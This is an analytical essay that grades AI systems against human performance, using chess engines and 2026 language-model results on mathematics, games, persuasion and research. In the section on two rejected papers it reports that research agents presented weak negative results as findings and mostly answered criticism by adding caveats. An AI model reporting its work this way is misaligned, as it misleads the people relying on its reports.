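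Speed is only part of an engine's advantage. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a neural network trained to judge each possible move without looking further ahead. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE's, so this doesn't make it Carlsen's equal. Still, it plays very well while examining only a few dozen moves per turn, whereas Stockfish examines half a million positions a second on one of Pohl's processor cores. The network's strength comes from its judgment of positions, which is closer to what Bostrom called quality than to speed.

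### Whether a person still improves an engine

Since 1998, chess players have run versions of the human-obsolescence test, which checks whether people still add anything to a system. That year Kasparov promoted "Advanced Chess", in which each player may consult an engine. His first opponent was Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4 to 0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The engines removed most of the difference between the two men, and the match ended 3 to 3.

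Freestyle tournaments then allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the best-known of these, in 2005, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, was knocked out earlier. The amateurs knew which engine to trust in each kind of position and when to spend more computing time on a line. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

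*Cyborg Periods*, an essay from the ACS research group, generalizes from cases like this one. In the human period of a field, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI does as well as the teams, and the human contribution is negligible or harmful. The essay puts chess in the AI period. A comment on the essay suggests telling the periods apart by asking how much of a $1,000 project budget should go to human labor and how much to AI. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even the last dollar to a person makes the result worse.

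Readers of the essay disputed the example. One asked for clear evidence that people add nothing, and found it surprisingly hard to find. Another argued that a team can't be weaker than its engine, because the person can always play the move it suggests. That is true if the person refrains from overriding the engine. The Algorithmic Bridge writes that engines became so good that even Carlsen would be a hindrance, and that teams often lost because of human mistakes. A third reader thought that a person might still contribute something, but that spending the same money on hardware would contribute more.

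If people can still improve on a chess engine's play, it should show in correspondence chess. Players have days for each move, and the game's international federation lets them use engines. The players decide which lines to analyze and for how long. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws, so a player who finds slightly better moves than the engine rarely gains an extra half point. Players do occasionally lose, so the combination of person and engine isn't perfect, but we can't tell from a loss which of them was at fault. To find out, organizers would have to enter engines without people, on the same hardware and for the same number of days.

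For games of a few hours, the evidence favors obsolescence, and the cyborg period of chess seems to have lasted ten or fifteen years, starting in 1998. For correspondence games, comparing teams with engines no longer settles the question. The two would probably get identical results, as the definition of obsolescence requires, but so would two teams of noticeably different skill.

### Games at piece odds

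Grandmasters can still play meaningful games against engines if the engine starts with a handicap. These games compare engines with people directly, unlike human and engine ratings from separate pools.

In 2016, the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, with a different handicap each time. It gave up a pawn in two games and a rook for a bishop or knight in another, and all three were drawn. In the last game, Nakamura got several free moves at the start, and Komodo won. These results suggest that an elite grandmaster needed a handicap of roughly one pawn to be Komodo's equal.

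In 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, rated around 2500, beat Komodo 5 to 1 when the engine started each game without a knight. By the Elo formula, that score puts Komodo with that handicap about 280 points below him, at the level of a strong amateur, though six games leave a wide margin of error. Later networks of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters in blitz games despite starting without a knight.

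These networks succeed partly because their developers trained them for such games. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it starts a knight down, it scores every continuation as bad and may end up in simple positions that any grandmaster can win. An engine that allows for human mistakes keeps the position complicated. Playing well against people is therefore partly a different skill from playing well against perfect opposition, and a single rating doesn't separate the two.

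The value of a handicap also depends on the players' skill. A knight decides a game between grandmasters, while two beginners can each lose one by accident and think nothing of it. Still, people can check whether an engine is able to give the best human player a pawn, whereas they can't check any definition of superintelligence in terms of thousands of experts in this way.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

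*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) partly tests Hall's claim that people could understand any specific thing a hyperhuman AI did. The study used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games.

The researchers looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from the ones it rejects. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept only those that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker, earlier version of the network, after training on example positions, chose better moves in new positions of the same type. It was new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than patterns from human games did.

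Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, without help. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the final puzzles than on the first ones, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. The study gave them no verbal explanation of the concepts, so they had to work them out from the examples.

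The result supports Hall to some extent, since people at the top of the human range learned something from a system above it within a few hours. But each player solved only a dozen or so puzzles per stage, and the smallest gain amounts to about one puzzle. No comparison group practiced on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from slightly easier positions. The teachability filter matters more, because the researchers had already thrown out the concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, which were most of the candidates. Any idea beyond human understanding would probably have been among them. The study therefore shows that some of the difference between AlphaZero and grandmasters is knowledge that people can acquire, but it doesn't show how much.

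### Draws and the top of the scale

In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero was plainly better, but its score of 64 percent implies a difference of only 100 Elo points.

A high draw rate limits how far one player's Elo rating can exceed another's. Suppose the weaker player can draw a fraction *d* of all games, whatever the opponent does. Even if the stronger player wins the rest, its average score is only 1 − *d*/2, which caps the rating difference at 400 × log₁₀((2 − *d*)/*d*).

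| Games the weaker player can always draw | Largest possible rating difference |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 512 points |
| 50 percent | 191 points |
| 90 percent | 35 points |
| 98 percent | 7 points |

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, an engine that never makes a losing mistake would draw every game against a perfect player and have the same rating, even if it evaluated positions much less accurately. Chess performance has an upper limit, though AI Impacts knew of none, because chess is a finite game and no player can do better than perfect play. Engines already play perfectly in endgames with seven or fewer pieces by looking up moves in tables that list the outcome of every position.

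Testers have responded by making the starting positions unfair. In *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), Graham Banks explains that his group uses balanced openings, and that the best engines search so deeply that they rarely beat each other, which keeps their ratings close together. Pohl instead starts games from openings that strongly favor White. Even so, 63.4 percent of his 39,000 games ended in draws, and Black won only 41 games. These games mainly measure how often an engine turns a given advantage into a win, or avoids losing from a given disadvantage. On this measure, Stockfish gained 94 points between version 16 in 2023 and version 19 in 2026, but part of that gain comes from Pohl's choice of openings.

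Kominek found the most extreme effect when he had several versions of Stockfish play only against themselves, searching more and more positions per move. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose past 4000. The newer versions could always draw some of the games, so their ratings levelled off near 3600. These ratings put the older versions about 400 points ahead, although Kominek had no doubt that the newer ones would beat them decisively in a direct match.

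Not every field has a ceiling of this kind. Research has no equivalent of a draw, and a proof can be followed by a deeper one. Chess is therefore a good guide to how a system passes the best person, but it says little about how far beyond that a general system could go.

### Which of Hall's labels fits

Judged only by its chess, Stockfish has passed Hall's diahuman phase and is at least epihuman. It plays better than any individual human, and can give up material and still compete with grandmasters. Chess results can't show whether it is hyperhuman at chess, Hall's word for the equal of a thousand epihuman AIs. A community of players without engines would lose to Stockfish or draw with it, and either result would fit both labels.

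As a complete system, Stockfish is hypohuman because it can only play chess. Hall placed most AI of 2007 at the same level. Stockfish also doesn't decide what to learn, an ability Hall expected AI to have late in the diahuman phase. AlphaZero taught itself chess, but it didn't choose the subject either. "Allohuman" describes AlphaZero better than any of the four levels, because it learned chess in a different way from people.

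So the same program is both hypohuman and at least epihuman, depending on whether the label describes the whole system or one skill. Morris and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing "Superhuman Narrow AI", which states both breadth and level. Hall's labels also need to state breadth. "Epihuman at chess, in games of a few hours, on a laptop" is clumsy, but it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

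## Language models against the stage boundaries

A language model's level varies from task to task, so it can't be graded with a single rating as a chess engine can. Morris and colleagues graded the leading models of 2023 "Emerging" overall. To be graded "Competent", a model would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. No existing benchmark can determine whether a model does, so anyone grading the models of late 2026 has to combine results from tests designed for other purposes.

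Four such tests differ in who the people were, what the AI could use and who did the scoring.

| Test | Human comparison | What the AI could use | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | None on this set | A tool for running programs | Epoch AI, with a program that checks final answers |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People playing the games for the first time | One of two harnesses | ARC Prize, by counting actions |
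| Persuasion in text chats | Laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers | A prompt telling it to argue with information | The people whose minds the persuaders tried to change |
| Chess (2025) | A grandmaster's estimate | No engine | The rules of the game |

### Research mathematics and unfamiliar games

In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level math problems with definite answers. The best model at the time solved about 5 percent of them. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new set and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated because it can no longer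 separate the best models.

The score doesn't translate into a percentile because Tier 4 has no human baseline. The closest thing to one is a competition on easier FrontierMath problems, which Epoch describes in *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025). About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours. The average team solved 19 percent of the problems, and the teams' combined solutions covered 35 percent. With more time they would surely have done better.

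Mathematicians wrote the Tier 4 problems, so the right specialist can presumably solve each one. But hardly anyone specializes in all the fields involved, so Astra's case is like that of the system that translates forty languages. Astra is almost certainly superhuman compared with any single mathematician across the whole set, but perhaps only equal to each problem's author on that problem.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the controls. People can solve all of the games, and ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. The best verified score was 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. On September 3, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models,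 and 99.9 percent on a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time.

Changing the harness therefore added 37 points, more than the 32.5 points between Claude Opus 5 and Astra, so a grade for Astra has to state which harness was used. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure for comparing models. It is less clear which score to compare with human results, because the people in the baseline could use their own memories however they liked, and a harness that helps a model keep track of a game may only give it an ability they already had. The 99.9 percent score fairly describes what a user gets if OpenAI's features work just as well on other tasks, but it overstates how well Astra adapts to something new if those features mostly help with games like these.

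Neither score is a percentile. A person who solves every game but takes more actions than the human baseline could score well below 100 percent.

### Persuasion and chess

The persuasion experiments have the best human comparison of the four. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models and people argued for British policy positions in text chats with members of the public, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The team works mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so the developers didn't grade their own models.

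| Persuader | Points gained over a chat on a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their earlier chats. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven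 years raised it by 7 pence.

Level 4 is a safer grade than Level 5, and it applies only to text chats. The AI outperformed everyone in the sample, but those 275 people can't represent everybody. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and friends may have an influence that strangers lack. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

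The chats also provide some evidence on factual accuracy, one of the weaknesses that kept models at Emerging in 2023. Some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others made far less accurate ones, and the participants could hardly tell the difference.

At chess, the same kind of system can rank very low. In August 2025, the data-science site Kaggle held a tournament for eight general models, which could not consult a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4 to 0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, put o3 at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800, roughly beginner level. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1200 would score about one point in 16,000 games against Carlsen at his peak.

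An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, had played better. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) estimated its rating at about 1750, although it tried illegal moves in 16 percent of its games. GPT-4, a stronger model in most respects, was much less dependable at chess. These ratings are too old to use for grading the models of late 2026, but they show that strong general ability did not guarantee a particular skill.

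Whether a model may use tools matters even more in chess than on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can run programs can install Stockfish and beat anybody. If people and systems get the same tools, as Google DeepMind's protocol requires, Carlsen can use Stockfish too, and the game mainly tests the engine.

### Learning, and deciding what to learn

Hall made learning the core of the diahuman phase and expected AIs near its end to decide for themselves what they need to know. A language model learns through training, which changes its internal settings, and its developers decide when to train it and with what data. In ordinary use those settings stay fixed, and the model learns from the text in its context, which may include notes saved by the harness.

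The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model can pick up the rules of an unfamiliar game from its context, but it has to start again the next time unless the harness saves what it worked out. This is a large part of why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Saved notes help, but a model that has to reread instructions before every task hasn't learned the task.

Researchers have also built models that update their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a small model rewrote new passages as training material and then trained on the result. Afterwards it answered more questions about the passages correctly, but it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned later ones. The researchers chose the passages, so the model decided only how to study them.

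There is less evidence about choosing what to learn. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company had thought of some of the questions its model answered in October, because the questions were very specialized or the answers contradicted what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model poses its own problems, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. Even if they are right, choosing a problem is only part of what Hall had in mind. A mathematician who lacks the background for a problem also has to notice what is missing and learn it.

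By this criterion, the models of late 2026 are somewhere in the middle of the diahuman phase. Early diahuman AI needs people to train it for each simple job, while current models take on complicated jobs that nobody specifically trained them for. But they don't yet build up skills over months of work, as a new employee does.

### Epihuman speed and human quality

The persuasion experiments also measured writing speed. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, or 34 words a minute. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived after a delay of less than a second. If a reply took a full second, the AI wrote more than 17,000 words a minute, about 500 times the debaters' rate. The delay may include only the wait before a reply begins, in which case the true rate is lower.

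Hall's four feats for epihuman AI set a time for reading and writing as well as for longer work.

| Feat | Hall's time | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Read an 80,000-word book | 1 second | Usually seconds to a minute or so, if the book fits into the context |
| Write a book of that length, with research | 2 to 3 hours | About 45 minutes for the writing alone, at a tenth of the rate above |
| Take a college course | 10 minutes | Can pass many exams already, but wouldn't retain a new course without notes or training |
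| Produce a lifetime's intellectual output | 2 weeks | Not shown |

Models exceed the writing speed Hall required of an epihuman AI and nearly reach the reading speed. He also required full comprehension and ample research, which speed doesn't guarantee. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra, with an updated harness, completes tasks on a computer 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares two models, so it doesn't help place Astra on Hall's scale.

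To separate speed from quality, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one group of AI persuaders to messages about as long as the coached debaters' and made them wait about 92 seconds before each reply. The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

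At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and its whole lead came from saying more in the same time. This fits Bostrom's speed superintelligence much better than his quality superintelligence. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, so he would have no reason to call the system AI+ on this evidence. The distinction may hardly matter to a charity or a political campaign, because nobody will limit the AI to human speed.

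### The work of a company

Hall thought an epihuman AI could stand in for a fairly large company. One of the larger jobs AI has done is porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Genewein and colleagues say AI moved its code, about 500,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. They cite Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, whose company Anthropic bought in December 2025, so this isn't an independent assessment.

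Suppose a programmer can translate and test 500 lines a day. The port would take one programmer 1,000 working days, or about four years, so finishing it in two weeks would take about 100 people. A team of 100 would probably take longer because they would have to coordinate their changes. That is the output of a medium-sized company, but 100 people is only a tenth of Hall's headcount for an epihuman AI.

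A port is also unusually easy to specify. The old program shows what the new one should do with any input, so tests can catch many mistakes. A company has to work out what users want and which features to drop, but the port required neither, so it isn't evidence that AI can do either.

### The work of an academic field

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, all from a model it had not released. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. By Hall's factor of a thousand, that would equal 3,000 hours of a person's time, or a year and a half of full-time work, which a mathematician could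 plausibly spend on an open problem.

The successes came from a set of roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of manuscripts answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing on about 9 percent of them. If the failures used as much computing power as the successes, each success took about 32 hours, including the time spent on failures, instead of three. That is still very little time, and mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try.

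For comparison with Hall's headcount, a thousand mathematicians who each write two papers a year would need about 19 weeks to write 722. This calculation doesn't account for how many of the papers are correct or worth having.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one paper also undermined two others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the 722 to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

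A formal verification is a version of a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI claims in its repository that roughly 42 percent of the main results have one, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third of all results.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found a mismatch between the paper and the code for the company's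 best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Hansen believes that the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

Mathematicians also make mistakes, so errors alone don't put the model below them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool it presents, OSVerify, found a significant mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. The main conclusions still held after revision. When the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it reported 96 errors in 47 papers published by mathematicians, all of them minor and correctable.

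Checking results is part of a field's work, and AI is getting much faster at it. Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company said they could do it in 30 hours. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no person had fully understood it. Hall expected only hyperhuman AI to comprehend all of science as a unified whole. Formalizing one enormous theorem is a small advance toward that, since it confirms that every step of the proof follows but doesn't show that anything understands the whole proof.

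Researchers also have to explain their results and decide which ones matter. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas, a physicist and mathematician at Harvard, thought the manuscripts' publication began a new era. Both can be right, since a correct proof may be nearly unreadable. OpenAI's model has done an impressive amount of one part of a field's work, but people still do most of the explaining and judging.

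### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more of what researchers do. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

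The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, tested them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

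By Hall's factor, the agents' six days should have equaled 16 years of a person's time. They finished with hours left but hadn't matched what people had done in months. They lacked the judgment to use the time they had, so more speed wouldn't have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss several limits of the study. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS also rejects most human submissions, so a rejection alone doesn't show that the AI is less able than a median researcher, though a score of 1 out of 6 is stronger evidence that it is.

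Two attempts are also very few. An agent with the same 9 percent success rate as OpenAI's model on its 4,000 problems would fail twice in a row 82 percent of the time. The rejections therefore don't contradict the mathematical results, though the similar mistakes in both papers suggest more than bad luck. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, OpenAI's own Codex, and nearly all the same problems appeared.

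The subject also matters, because a proof answers a question already stated exactly, and a mathematician or a computer can check it. The agents had to decide what evidence would answer their question and whether they had enough of it. Mathematicians also make such decisions when they choose which questions are worth asking, but the manuscripts don't show how well OpenAI's model does that.

### One model, several grades

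Astra alone would get several different grades, and treating all these results as one system's would be misleading because they come from different models. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a model that the public cannot use, and the rejected papers came from a model older than Astra. In the February 2026 pilot of First Proof, a test organized by mathematicians, companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models, according to Scientific American.

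| Criterion | Grade for GPT-6 Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, for mathematics with checkable answers | Exceptional or Superhuman | Solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Levels of AGI overall, if "most" means more than half the tasks | Probably Competent | Strong at mathematics and programming, and the weak tasks don't count |
| Levels of AGI overall, if "most" means 90 percent | Emerging, until more tests exist | Little evidence on lasting learning and open-ended judgment |
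| Hall, by learning | Middle of the diahuman phase | Learns within a session, while its developers control its training |
| Hall, by writing speed | Epihuman | Writes many times as fast as a person |
| Hall, by the work of a company or field | Not shown | The larger projects used other models, or people did part of the work |

The last row takes into account ten earlier results by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its system generated the arguments and its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs.

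OpenAI's Greg Brockman holds the higher view, and welcomed the era of AGI when Astra came out. The best argument for it is based on judging a system by what it can do. A person who could solve research problems across mathematics, work out an unfamiliar game and write a competent essay on almost any subject would be well above the median in most kinds of mental work. We would still call that person intelligent if they had amnesia and took careful notes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had a weaker case for it in 2023, when models were still unreliable at mathematics.

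Genewein and colleagues grade current models lower. Their report mentions OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts and the Bun port, but still treats AGI as something that may come within reach in the next decade or less. They define AGI at about the Competent level, which implies that current models are below it. Legg worked on both schemes, so this is the closest thing to an updated grade from the designers of the Levels of AGI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the study of the rejected papers, defend a narrower version of this view in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

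The strongest argument for the lower grade is that models do best where a program can check the answer, and much skilled work can't be checked that way. Models also miss errors in their own reasoning. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify found an error that invalidated the proof. An employer who can't check the work needs a system that can detect when it might be wrong, and *Levels of AGI* includes that ability among the required tasks.

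The higher view seems better supported for "Competent" if "most" means more than half. A system can then reach that level while lacking a few abilities, and mathematics is no longer one of the missing ones. "Expert" is much harder to defend because Astra would have to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, including many where nobody has made a comparison with a human sample. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which would at least show whether the weakness in judgment persists.
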